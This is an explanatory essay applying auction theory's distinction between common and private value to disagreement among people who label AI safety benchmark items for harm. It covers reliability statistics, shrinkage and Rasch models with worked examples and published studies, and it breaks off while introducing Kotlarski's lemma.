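# Separating Shared and Personal Judgement in Harm Labels for AI Safety Benchmarks

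## Harm labels, and the auction theory of common and private value

A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases that developers use to measure how often an AI model produces harmful output, or how well a safety filter catches it. Each test case needs a label, such as "harmful" or "safe". People usually assign these labels, or check labels that another AI model has assigned, and they often disagree. One person may have misread the case, while another understood it but has a different idea of what counts as harm. A benchmark that publishes a single label per case merges these differences into that label.

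Economists who study auctions have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. Bidders offer different amounts for the same object because it is worth different amounts to them or because they estimate a single worth differently. Auction theory therefore splits a valuation into a part common to all bidders and a part private to each, and some econometricians try to recover the two parts from the bids. Harm ratings can be split in the same way. No published work appears to apply the auction model explicitly to harm raters, so extending it to them is an argument by analogy.

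### How a benchmark gets its labels

An item is a prompt, answer or image that a benchmark needs judged for harm, and a rater is a person who judges it. Usually a few raters work separately on each item, answering a yes/no question or choosing a point on a scale. The benchmark's builders then take a majority vote or an average.

Labelling procedures vary a good deal. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) presents a benchmark called DiagSafe, for which three trained experts labelled each model answer against a written specification. The majority label became the "human gold standard", and all three experts agreed 97.88% of the time before any discussion. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used a language model to assign the labels and people to check a sample. Ten raters judged whether each sampled answer broke a stated safety rule. The human majority matched the model's label for 82.7%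 of these answers, with 5–5 ties counted as mismatches. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated every answer on a five-point scale. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts used a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and discussed ambiguous cases until they reached consensus.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, which is far more ratings per item than usual. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a question about trafficking children marked the top. Raters were told to use their own values and judgement between these anchors. In *BabelSafe*, by contrast, raters applied a rule written by someone else. Such a rule leaves less room for personal views, so high agreement among raters who follow one is weak evidence that people agree about harm in general.

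Developers use the finished labels to score models and test filters, and the results can depend heavily on how raters' disagreements are settled. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, pairs of raters judged model answers harmful or safe. Their agreement was low, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the 382 cases where both raters agreed, the harm rate was 17.5%. An additional rater settled the 143 disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. These counts imply that the overall rate would have been about 13% if that rater had called every disputed case safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful.

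Li, Mire and colleagues point out that current practice often treats such disagreement as statistical noise to average out, and they argue that much of it reflects legitimate differences of viewpoint. Whether averaging is right depends on how much of a harm judgement is shared and how much is personal. Auction theory has precise terms for these, common value and private value.

### Private, common and interdependent values

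In auction theory, a signal is the information one person holds about an object's value. Suppose you bid for a painting to hang on your own wall and will never sell it. Its value to you depends on how much you enjoy looking at it, and nothing the other bidders know would change that. Economists call this case private values. William Vickrey built the first full theory of auctions on it in 1961.

An oil tract, by contrast, holds the same amount of oil whoever drills for it, and to a first approximation it yields the same profit. Each company makes its own estimate with its own geologists, but would probably revise it after seeing a rival's test results. This is the common value case, in which the object is worth the same to everyone and people differ only in their estimates. In 1969 Robert Wilson worked out how to bid in such cases, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements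 to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), written when Wilson and Paul Milgrom won the Nobel memorial prize in economics.

If you might resell the painting in ten years, its value to you depends on both your own enjoyment and the resale price, which depends on what other people see in it. The general case, in which a person's value depends partly on other people's signals, is called interdependent values. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) uses the more familiar example of a house, where a buyer cares about both the floor plan and what the next buyer will pay. Rasmusen (2006) notes in *Auctions* that most real auctions are mixtures of this kind.

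Athey and Haile (2006), in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, turn the distinction into a formula. Write U₁ for what the object is worth to bidder 1, and X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ for the signals of all n bidders. Values are private if

E[U₁ | X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ] = E[U₁ | X₁],

and likewise for every other bidder. In words, bidder 1's best estimate of her own value stays the same when she learns everyone else's signal. If her estimate rises whenever another bidder's signal rises, values are not private. (Athey and Haile call that whole class "common values" and keep "pure common values" for the oil-tract case. Other economists say "interdependent", the usage adopted here.)

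The same test applies to a rater who is shown what the others answered and why. If she is judging whether a joke offends her, their answers are irrelevant. If she is judging whether a recommended drug dose is dangerous, a pharmacist's disagreement should change her mind. If she is judging whether a remark would humiliate the people it describes, her answer should depend partly on how those people hear it.

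Athey and Haile explicitly separate correlation between bidders from the distinction between common and private values. Bidders' private values can be strongly correlated, for instance when they follow the same fashion in painting, and bidders can also receive independent signals about a pure common value. So agreement between raters does not by itself show that they have detected a fact.

### Milgrom and Weber's general model

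Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, put all of these cases into one model. Each bidder i receives a signal Xᵢ. The object also has qualities S₁, …, Sₘ that affect its value, some of which the seller may know, such as an expert's appraisal. The value of the object to bidder i is

Vᵢ = u(S, Xᵢ, the other bidders' signals),

where the function u is the same for everyone and never falls when one of its inputs rises. It treats the other bidders alike, so it matters what their signals are but not who holds which. The private-value case drops the qualities and the other signals, leaving Vᵢ = Xᵢ. The common-value case keeps a single quality and nothing else, so that Vᵢ = S₁ for every bidder, and the signals serve only as clues to S₁.

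Milgrom and Weber use a painting to show why the general version is needed. The private-value model fails for a painting if the buyer may resell it, if the buyer enjoys it partly because others admire it, or if nobody is sure that it is authentic. Harm judgements have close counterparts to each part of the general version. A rater has her own reaction to an item (her Xᵢ), the item has properties that do not depend on anyone's reaction (S), and some harms lie largely in how other people take the words.

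This model assumes affiliation, an idea that appears often in the auction literature. Affiliation means that a high value of one bidder's signal makes high values of the other signals, and of the object's qualities, more likely. A bidder who finds a painting very beautiful should therefore think it more likely that others admire it too.

The winner's curse arises when the value has a common part, because the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest of several honest estimates is usually too high. A bidder who ignores this overpays on average, so a careful bidder offers less than her estimate.

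### From a product to a sum

The general model is too flexible to take straight to data, because u could be almost anything. Li, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Conditionally independent private information in OCS wildcat auctions*, gave it a simpler form for their study of drilling rights on the US outer continental shelf. In their model each bidder's information is the product of two independent parts that the researcher cannot see. One part belongs to the object and is the same for all bidders; the other belongs to the individual bidder:

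signal = (object's part) × (bidder's part).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log signal = log(object's part) + log(bidder's part).

Suppose the object's part of a tract is 40, in millions of dollars. One company's geologists are optimistic by a factor of 1.5 and another's are pessimistic by a factor of 0.5, so the signals are 60 and 20. In natural logarithms these are 4.09 = 3.69 + 0.41 and 3.00 = 3.69 − 0.69, up to rounding. The shared 3.69 cancels when one log signal is subtracted from the other. Across many tracts, this shared part is why signals about the same tract resemble each other.

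Conditional independence, the assumption named in the title, is what makes this useful. It means that once the common part is known, one bidder's departure from it gives no information about another's, so any resemblance between signals must come from the common part. Raters who talk until they agree, as the *GuardTrace-VL* experts did over their ambiguous cases, break this assumption because each person's final answer partly reflects the others' views.

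The proportion of variation that is common differs from market to market. Li, Perrigne and Vuong found that in the oil auctions the common part of bidders' information varied much less than the individual part. Krasnokutskaya (2004), in *Identification and Estimation in Highway Procurement Auctions Under Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity*, applied the same product structure to the costs of road maintenance contracts in Michigan and found the reverse. The common part accounts for 75% of the variation in costs according to her abstract, and 85% according to her introduction. The theory does not fix the proportion, so for harm ratings too it has to be measured for each kind of item and each group of raters.

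The two studies also differ in what the bidders know. Michigan's road builders visit the site and can see the common part of the cost, which is hidden only from the economist. In the model of the oil auctions, the bidders cannot see the common part either. Haile and Kitamura (2018), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity in Auctions*, warn that the two situations can have very different implications even though the equations look alike. Both situations occur in harm ratings, since every rater can see that an answer includes a threat, but few can tell whether a set of technical instructions would work.

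### The rating model

Ratings on a scale need no logarithms, since one can write them as a sum from the start:

rating = average + c + a + p + e, with c = h + b.

The average is taken over all items and all raters. The common component, c, is the part of an item's ratings that the whole rater population shares. Rater severity, a, is one person's tendency to rate everything high or low. The private component, p, is that person's lasting departure from the common component on this item, beyond their general severity. Occasion noise, e, is whatever would change if the same person judged the same item again on another day.

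The second equation splits the common component into true harm, h, and shared bias, b. True harm is the part that reflects how harmful the item is, if there is such a fact. Shared bias is an error common to most raters.

To fix the meaning of the terms, let c average zero across items, a average zero across raters, and p average zero both across raters for every item and across items for every rater. c therefore depends on both the item and the population of raters. It may change if the raters come from another country, or if lawyers replace crowd workers, even when the item's wording stays the same. In the product model, a single bidder-specific factor covers everything that a, p and e cover here, which is one reason the rating model has more terms.

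In an invented example, a chatbot recommends a dangerously high dose of a common painkiller. Three raters score the answer from 0 to 100, and the average over all items and raters is 50. True harm is h = +20, so a perfectly informed judge would give the answer 70. Most people do not know the safe limit and underrate the danger, so b = −10. Therefore c = h + b = +10, and if the whole population rated the answer many times, the mean score would approach 60.

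| Rater | Average | c | a | p | e | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 50 | +10 | +8 | +2 | −4 | 66 |
| Omar | 50 | +10 | −5 | −2 | −7 | 46 |
| Ruth | 50 | +10 | +2 | −18 | +1 | 45 |

Mia rates everything severely. Omar skimmed the answer; on a typical day he would have given it 53. Ruth read it carefully, and she consistently believes that adults are entitled to medical information and that chatbots should provide it.

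Suppose the benchmark counts anything above 50 as harmful. A majority vote then labels the item safe, two to one, while averaging labels it harmful, at 52.3. Both results are below the population's 60 and further below the true 70. Omar's carelessness decided the vote, since a rating of 53 from him would have reversed it. But his 46 is almost the same as Ruth's 45, and a builder who sees only the ratings can't tell that his was careless and hers reflected conviction.

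The benchmark has three ratings from which to work out twelve unknowns: the average, h, b, and an a, p and e for each rater. Adding a fourth rater would bring one more rating and three more unknowns, so more data does not guarantee an answer. Econometricians say an unknown quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Whether it is identified depends on the kind of data and on assumptions such as conditional independence.

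### Three separations, and two meanings of "private"

Three questions about the model matter for a benchmark, and they need different evidence.

One is how to separate c from everything else in the ratings. A label that mostly reflects c would be much the same with a new set of raters. A label's reliability is the share of its variation that would reappear with new raters.

To separate p from e, we have to distinguish raters like Ruth from raters like Omar. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies disagreement over whether social media posts are hateful or merely offensive, had this difficulty with three raters per post. It acknowledges in its limitations section that a 2–1 split might come from a real difference in where people draw the line, or from one person misreading the post.

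Separating h from b is the hardest of the three. When nearly everyone underrates the harm of the painkiller answer, the ratings agree and the label is highly reliable, but it is still wrong. A label's validity is how far it reflects true harm, and not merely whatever raters agree on.

The word "private" is also ambiguous, because the −18 in the table for Ruth could be either an error or a legitimate personal view. If harm is like an oil tract, there is one right answer, and a benchmark does well to average out her departure from it. But harm may be more like a painting for one's own wall, in which case there is nothing to correct. There is then no h for the ratings to be right or wrong about, and c is just the population's average opinion.

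The product model has the same ambiguity. Li, Perrigne and Vuong treat private values and a pure common value as the two extremes of one framework. At the private extreme, a bidder's whole signal, including the individual part, is what the object is worth to her. At the common extreme, only the object's part counts towards its value, and the individual part is error. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong showed that one generally cannot tell from bids alone which extreme applies. Jacob Goeree and Theo Offerman avoided part of the problem by modelling bidders who hold a separate signal about each component. Most benchmarks collect one rating per person per item, so they face the problem that Laffont and Vuong described.

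### Where the analogy is loose

Raters do not bid, win or pay, which in some respects makes their answers easier to interpret. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder pays what she bid, bidders have a reason to offer less than the object is worth to them, so econometricians need a theory of strategic behaviour to infer values from bids. Honest ratings can be interpreted without such a theory. But a company that misjudges an oil tract loses money, whereas *BabelSafe* paid its raters $12 an hour, and an hourly wage gives a rater little reason to look hard at a difficult item. Occasion noise may well be larger as a result.

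Harm labelling ordinarily has no winner's curse, because there is no winner and an average gives the highest rating no special weight. The curse would occur under a rule that marks an item harmful whenever any single rater objects. Such a rule selects the highest rating, including any error in it, and that rating is likely to overstate the harm by more when there are more raters.

Money also gives bidders a common unit. A bid of $60 million means the same from any company, but two raters who think an item is equally harmful may score it 70 and 85. The severity term a corrects for a rater whose scores are all shifted up or down, but not for one who uses only the middle of the scale.

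The most serious gap is that, for most items on a safety benchmark, nobody ever observes an outcome that would settle how harmful the item was. Oil companies eventually drill, so the economist Robert Porter could check bids against outcomes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how he used the amounts of oil extracted, together with costs and prices, to work out what winning bidders had earned. A few harm judgements, such as the one about the painkiller dose, allow a similar check.

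Nobody has studied harm raters as bidders, so the evidence on these separations comes from research that uses other terms. Auction economists write about "unobserved heterogeneity", statisticians about measurement error and rater reliability, and language technology researchers about annotator disagreement. Some links between these fields have already been published. Li, Perrigne and Vuong note that splitting a bidder's information into its two parts is related to a measurement error problem with several indicators, which are imperfect readings of one hidden quantity.

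## Estimating the shared part by averaging many raters

Averaging several people's ratings of an item gives an estimate of the common component, c. The quality of the estimate depends on how much c varies from item to item compared with everything else in a rating. We can estimate this relative variation by comparing the ratings of pairs of raters, without knowing c for any single item.

### Why two raters' covariance measures the shared part

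Suppose Mia and Omar rate the same long list of items. The covariance of their ratings measures how much the ratings rise and fall together. To compute it, we subtract each rater's own average from their rating of each item, multiply the two differences for that item, and average these products over all items.

In the rating model, the overall average and a rater's severity are the same on every item, so subtracting each rater's own average removes both. That leaves

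Mia: c + p(Mia) + e(Mia)

Omar: c + p(Omar) + e(Omar).

Multiplying the two lines out gives nine products. One is c × c, and its average over the items is the variance of c. Each of the other eight pairs two different quantities, such as c × e(Omar) or p(Mia) × p(Omar). If the raters' departures are independent of c and of each other, positive products on some items offset negative products on others, and all eight average out to zero. Therefore

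covariance(Mia, Omar) = variance of c.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) treats severity as a random quantity and gives the same kind of nine-term expansion line by line, in which again only one term remains.

The main concern is the product p(Mia) × p(Omar). By definition, p averages zero across the rater population on every item, so if a builder draws raters at random from a large population and they work alone, this product averages zero over the possible pairs. But it may not average zero for a particular pair. If Mia and Omar are both nurses, they may depart from the population in the same direction on medical items, and their covariance will then overstate the variance of c.

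### Reliability with one rater and with many

In an invented example with ratings on a 0 to 100 scale, the variances are 300 for c, 100 for a, 250 for p and 150 for e, which add up to 800. The standard deviation of c is the square root of 300, or about 17, so the whole population's average rating of a typical item is about 17 points above or below the overall average.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between items. It has two common versions, which *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) sets out side by side. The absolute-agreement version counts severity as error:

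300 / (300 + 100 + 250 + 150) = 0.375.

The consistency version removes severity first:

300 / (300 + 250 + 150) = 0.43.

The second figure is also the correlation between two typical raters across items, since their covariance is 300 and each rater's ratings have a variance of 700.

Averaging helps because c is the same in every rating of an item while p and e are not. When k raters judge an item, independent departures partly cancel, and the variance of their average is 400 / k. The reliability of the average is then

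reliability with k raters = 300 / (300 + 400 / k).

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a general form of this in 1910. If R is the reliability of one rater, then

reliability with k raters = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

With R = 0.43 and three raters, this gives 0.69, so if a second panel of three people rated the same items, the two panels' averages would correlate at about 0.69.

| Raters per item | Variance left from p and e | Reliability, severity removed | Reliability if every item gets different raters |
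|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 133 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first few extra raters bring most of the gain. Going from one rater to three adds 0.26, whereas going from ten to a hundred adds only 0.10.

A single real rating can be much less reliable. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses people's ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. It splits each photograph's raters into two random halves, correlates the halves' averages and applies the Spearman–Brown formula, which implies a reliability of 0.138 for a single rating. Two people rating the same photograph differed by at least one point 73.8% of the time.

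Low reliability also limits how well a model can score. A model that predicted c exactly would still disagree with a noisy label. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantics, notes that the correlation between the two would be the square root of the label's reliability. For the street photographs, this ceiling was 0.366 with one rating per photograph and 0.870 with twenty. In the invented example, a perfect safety filter would have a correlation of only 0.83 with the three-rater average.

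Reliability depends on the items as well as on the raters. If a builder dropped the clear cases from the invented benchmark, the variance of c might fall from 300 to 100. Single-rater reliability would then fall from 0.43 to 0.20, even if the same people rated just as carefully. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which scores AI models on several dimensions, reports a reliability of only 0.60 for safety. It attributes this to nearly all the models scoring close to the top, rather than to low agreement between raters. Low reliability on a benchmark of borderline prompts may also be due to a narrow range of scores.

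### Why every rater should judge every item

In a crossed design, where every rater judges every item, a strict rater raises every item's average by the same amount, so the comparison between items doesn't change. But if different raters judge each item, and item X happens to get raters with a severity of +10 while item Y gets raters with a severity of −10, the items' averages will differ by 20 points even if c is the same for both. This is why the values in the last column of the table are lower than those in the column before it.

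A crossed design also makes rater severity measurable. When each item has its own raters, nobody can tell whether a high average reflects the item or the raters. For such data, *ICCDesign* (2026), a software package for planning reliability studies, therefore uses a simpler model with no separate term for raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita and Welty (2026) describe the usual practice in AI evaluation as collecting 3 to 5 ratings per item without persistent rater identifiers. This makes the problem worse, because nobody can work out afterwards which raters were strict.

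Raters can differ widely in severity. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a benchmark in which three people rated emojis that language models had produced for given sentences. Differences between the three people accounted for 29.1% of the variation from random factors, against 7.3% for differences between items. Rating emojis is more a matter of taste than of harm, but *DisaBench* found something similar for harmful prompts. The median harm ratings of its four raters ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Differences in severity therefore explain much of their disagreement about whole categories, though averaging over a category hides disagreement about single prompts.

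A crossed design does not help when a fixed cut-off decides the label. Generalizability theory, the branch of statistics that splits ratings into components like these, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the items, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that raise or lower every score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this distinction for ratings by language models, and the same distinction applies to people. In the invented example, the average severity of a panel of three has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Suppose the items' averages follow a bell curve centred on a cut-off of 50, so that a typical panel would label half of them harmful. A panel that is 5.8 points too strict would label about 61% harmful but rank the items in the same order.

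### Shrinking an item's average towards the mean

Suppose three raters give an item an average of 80 when the overall average is 50, and severity has already been removed. The best guess for the whole population's average is below 80. An item's average can be high because c is high or because p and e happened to be positive, and when the average is extreme, both have usually contributed.

The size of the correction follows from the variances. Write d for the item's average minus the overall average, so that d = c + noise. We want the weight w that makes w × d as close as possible to c, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. That weight is

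w = covariance(c, d) / variance(d) = 300 / (300 + 400 / k),

which is the reliability of the average. The estimate is therefore

overall average + reliability × (item's average − overall average).

For this item, the estimate of the shared part is 50 + 0.69 × 30 = 70.8. With ten raters and the same average of 80, it would be 76.5.

Shrinkage matters most when items have different numbers of raters. An item that ten people rated 76 on average shrinks to 72.9, but it overtakes an item that three people rated 80 because the three-rater item shrinks more. When every item has the same number of raters, shrinkage keeps them in the same order but can still move items across a cut-off. A rule that labels everything above 75 as harmful would include the three-rater item before shrinkage but not after.

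With three raters, shrinkage reduces the typical error in the invented example from 11.5 points to 9.6, but it doesn't improve the estimate for every item. The three ratings of the painkiller answer averaged 52.3, and shrinkage moves this to 51.6, slightly further from the population average of 60. A builder should also keep the raw averages, because shrinkage pulls the score of an unusually dangerous item towards the scores of ordinary ones.

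### PluriHarms

PluriHarms (Li et al., ICLR 2026) is a nearly ideal data set for these methods because all 100 raters judged all 150 prompts. Li and colleagues started from 5,692 existing prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from benign to plainly harmful. They then used a search algorithm to choose 150, aiming 84% of the selection at the middle of that range. The raters, all based in the United States, saw the prompts in random order and took a median of 65 minutes. The 100 exclude eight people who failed attention checks. On a few extra prompts with obvious answers, the average rating was 92 for the harmful ones and 7 for the benign ones, so people used the scale as intended.

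A hundred raters per prompt should give very reliable averages. To see how reliable, we need the size of c relative to the other components, and Li and colleagues do not report this. They report how well various predictors explain the ratings, as a share of the variance (R²):

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the kind of harmful action it involves | 0.273 |
| Traits of the rater, such as education or experience of online toxicity | 0.023 |
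| Traits of the rater, with interactions between traits | 0.069 |

These figures set minimum sizes for two of the components. A prompt's features are the same for every rater, so they can explain only variation in c. If they explain 27% of the variance, c must make up at least about 27% among these prompts, and probably more, because no list of features captures everything about a prompt. Li and colleagues also tried predictors from the internal activations of a language model and reached 0.391. In their appendix, they compare this with 0.273 but also describe it as a prediction of mean ratings. If the figure is for individual ratings, the minimum rises to 39%.

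If c makes up only 27% of the variance (the lower minimum) and everything else counts as independent error, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.97 for the average of 100 raters and 0.53 for the average of three. The PluriHarms averages are therefore good estimates of c for people like these raters. With three raters per prompt, a common number elsewhere, nearly half the variation in the labels could come from chance and the choice of raters.

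The trait figures concern severity alone. A rater's education is the same for all 150 prompts, so on its own it can explain only why that person's ratings are generally high or low. Severity therefore makes up at least 7% of the variance in this group. People may still differ widely in their views of harm despite these small figures, because two raters could have the same average and disagree on every prompt, and these two models would not capture that disagreement. Combinations of traits and prompt features could in principle explain part of p, and Li and colleagues found many statistically significant ones. But their models that included both kinds of predictor explained only about 30% of the variance in total, so the measured traits predict little of p, however large it is.

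There is also reason to doubt the individual trait effects, because the model behind them allowed each prompt its own level but did not do the same for each rater. It therefore treated a person's 150 ratings as largely separate evidence about traits such as education, when there were only 100 people to compare. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for differences between both items and raters in their analysis of harmful-language data sets. In the full versions of two of these data sets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no rater trait had a clear effect of its own. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that their separate term for each rater may explain the difference. Severity may depend mostly on the individual, in which case a benchmark builder has to measure it and cannot predict it from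 a questionnaire.

Li and colleagues also gave language models 100 of the prompts with ratings and asked them to predict each person's ratings of the other 50. The best model's average error was 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was given that person's own ratings, and 0.256 when it was given mean ratings instead. The gap between these errors cannot be occasion noise, because it shows that individuals differ from the mean in ways that carry over to new prompts.

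But the gap reflects both severity and the private component. A model given 100 of someone's ratings can adjust for her rating everything 15 points high, which alone would improve its predictions. In the invented example, with bell-shaped variation, a predictor that used only c would miss a typical rating by 18 points. Including each rater's severity would reduce this to 16, and including p as well would reduce it to 10. One could separate these effects in PluriHarms by adding each rater's usual offset to the prediction from mean ratings and seeing how much of the gap remained, but Li and colleagues do not report this test. The remaining error of 0.195 doesn't measure occasion noise either, because it includes whatever the language model failed to learn.

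A direct calculation would settle much of this, and none appears to have been published, even though Li and colleagues have released the data. It needs three quantities, called mean squares. The one for prompts is 100 times the variance of the 150 prompt averages. The one for raters is 150 times the variance of the 100 rater averages. The residual one measures the variation left after subtracting both kinds of average. Then

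variance of c = (mean square for prompts − residual) / 100

variance of a = (mean square for raters − residual) / 150

variance of p and e together = residual.

If PluriHarms had the variances of the invented example, the three mean squares would be about 30,400, 15,400 and 400, and the calculation would recover the variances as 300, 100 and 400. *How Far Are We?* (2026) shows how to combine the same quantities into an absolute-agreement ICC. The calculation could not split the 400 into p and e, because each rater scored each prompt only once. *ICCDesign* states this limit as a general rule. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses other methods to look for inconsistent raters in the PluriHarms data.

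Other safety data sets offer partial comparisons. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses more than 100,000 ratings of chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. Differences between conversations and between raters together explained 58.8% of the variance on the statistical model's underlying scale, leaving about 41% for p and e. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports an overall inter-rater reliability of 0.24 for the harmfulness of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, with about 32 ratings per pair. If that statistic behaves like an intraclass correlation, the reliability of an average is about 0.91 with 32 raters and 0.49 with three.

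### Three psychiatrists

Single ratings aren't necessarily reliable, even when they come from experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly it stated the limits of what an AI can offer. They had a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute training session, then worked independently.

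The absolute-agreement ICC, which counts differences in raters' severity as error, was 0.269 for a single rater, pooled over all factors. For the average of all three raters it was 0.525, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists. The ICC for individual factors ranged from 0.087 for the limits of AI to 0.295 for active listening.

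Some of the disagreement came from differences in the raters' severity. Their overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, and the rater with the highest average, A, scored above the one with the lowest, C, in 52% of comparisons and below in only 15%. Jafari and colleagues describe C as the strictest. That is clear for empathy and for the limits of AI, but less so for the two harm factors, because the paper describes their scales inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results section a high harm score means more harm. C gave the highest harm scores of the three, which would make C the most lenient rater on harm under the first definition and the strictest under the second.

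On the limits of AI, C scored answers 1.69 points lower than A on average. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. Adding 1.69 to all of C's scores would make the two averages equal but do little to help rank the answers, since C's scores barely distinguished between them.

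Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for this factor. Alpha is another agreement statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored an answer high, the others scored it low. This conflicts with the ICC for the same factor, which is small but positive and therefore requires a positive average covariance between the raters. A constant gap between raters is enough to push alpha below zero, and the raters' averages show such a gap.

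Disagreement also varied by type of answer. It was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal ideation or self-harm, and smallest for answers about ADHD. For simplicity, the invented example uses the same variances for every item. If p and e vary more on answers about suicide, a benchmark's overall reliability overstates how reliable those labels are.

Jafari and colleagues argue that more raters would not resolve the disagreement, because the psychiatrists had coherent but different clinical philosophies and the average of their scores matches none of them. The interviews support the claim that the psychiatrists had such philosophies. They are weaker evidence about how much of the disagreement came from philosophy and how much from carelessness because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody rated the same answer twice. More psychiatrists would give a more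 reliable average, so the objection is that this average may not be worth having.

### Removing severity with a Rasch model

Subtracting each rater's average removes differences in severity if everyone has judged the same items. If people judged different items, someone who was given unusually dangerous ones can look strict. Subtraction also doesn't correct for raters who use only the middle of the scale. A many-facet Rasch model deals with both problems by estimating the items and the raters together. The "facets" are the things that influence a score, here the item and the rater.

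In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), vets and veterinary students read claims from AI answers and rated how much harm could follow if a claim was wrong and a vet acted on it. The scale ran from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). A drug dose would score 5, for instance, and the name of a statistical test would score 1. Three of the fifteen raters judged each claim, and their agreement was moderate (alpha = 0.467). The study used an alternative to plain averaging, which treats raters as interchangeable, because these raters used the scale differently.

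In their model each claim has a position θ on a hidden scale of potential harm, and each rater has a threshold for every step up the scale. The odds that rater r chooses score k over the score just below it are

exp(θ − threshold of r for k).

If a claim lies exactly at a rater's threshold between two scores, the rater is equally likely to give either one. For a claim with θ = 1, a rater whose threshold for a 4 is at 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. A rater whose threshold is at 2 is 2.7 times as likely to give a 3 as a 4. If the first gives a 4 and the second a 3, both scores are consistent with the same θ.

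Fitting the model means finding the positions and thresholds that best explain all the scores at once. If one person regularly scores higher than other raters on the claims they have in common, the model assigns that person lower thresholds. This works without a crossed design as long as the panels overlap enough to connect every rater with the rest. Finally, Kartáč and colleagues averaged the thresholds across raters and labelled each claim with the score expected from a rater with those average thresholds.

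The resulting claim positions had a reliability of 0.76. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the alpha of 0.467 gives 0.72 for a plain average of three raters, so the correction may have improved reliability only slightly, though the two statistics are not strictly comparable. A small improvement would fit the finding that most raters were similar in overall severity, with one outlier, and differed more in where they placed individual thresholds. The model should help more when raters differ as much as the psychiatrists did.

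Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the differences between raters were systematic and did not come from inconsistent scoring, because each rater's residuals were about as large as the model predicts. But the model predicts a good deal of random variation, and it counts any lasting personal view of a particular claim as part of that variation. For example, it would count as random a vet's consistent view that sedatives are more dangerous than her colleagues think. The model removes a and differences in how raters use the scale, but it does not separate the private component, p, from e.

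### An average recovers c, whatever c consists of

All of these methods rely on how raters agree and differ, so they cannot separate the two parts of c, true harm (h) and shared bias (b). In the invented example, the variance of 300 could come entirely from h, or from an h with a variance of 200 and an uncorrelated b with a variance of 100. The covariance between two raters would be 300 in both cases, so the intraclass correlation, the table of reliabilities and the shrinkage weights would be identical. A Rasch model would also place the items in the same positions, because b moves every rater's score for an item in the same direction.

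Ten thousand raters would therefore give the painkiller answer an average very close to 60 instead of the true 70, and adding another ten thousand would only make the estimate of 60 more precise.

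## When the shared part can be recovered from correlated ratings

The covariance of two raters' ratings gives the variance of c, but two benchmarks with the same variance can have very different distributions of c. In the invented example, c has a mean of 50 and a variance of 300. If c follows a bell curve, about 12% of the items have a population average rating above 70. If half the items sit at about 33 and half at about 67, the variance is the same, but no item is above 70. A builder who wants to choose a cut-off, or to know whether the items fall into two clear groups, needs the whole distribution of c.

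Kotlarski's lemma shows how two ratings per item can be enough to recover the shared part. Auction economists use it to separate the common part of bidders' information from the individual part. The lemma needs stronger assumptions than the covariance method, and harm ratings violate some of them.

### Kotlarski's lemma

Suppose two people rate a long list of items, and

X₁ = M + U₁

X₂ = M + U₂.

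We see the ratings X₁ and X₂ but not the three parts behind them, M, U₁ and U₂. If these parts are independent and U₁ averages zero, the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ (how often each pair of ratings occurs) determines the distribution of each part. We don't have to assume that any part follows a bell curve. Kotlarski (1967) proved an early version of this result in *On Characterizing the Gamma and the Normal Distribution*, as a step towards a different one, and Tong Li and Quang Vuong introduced it to econometrics in 1998.

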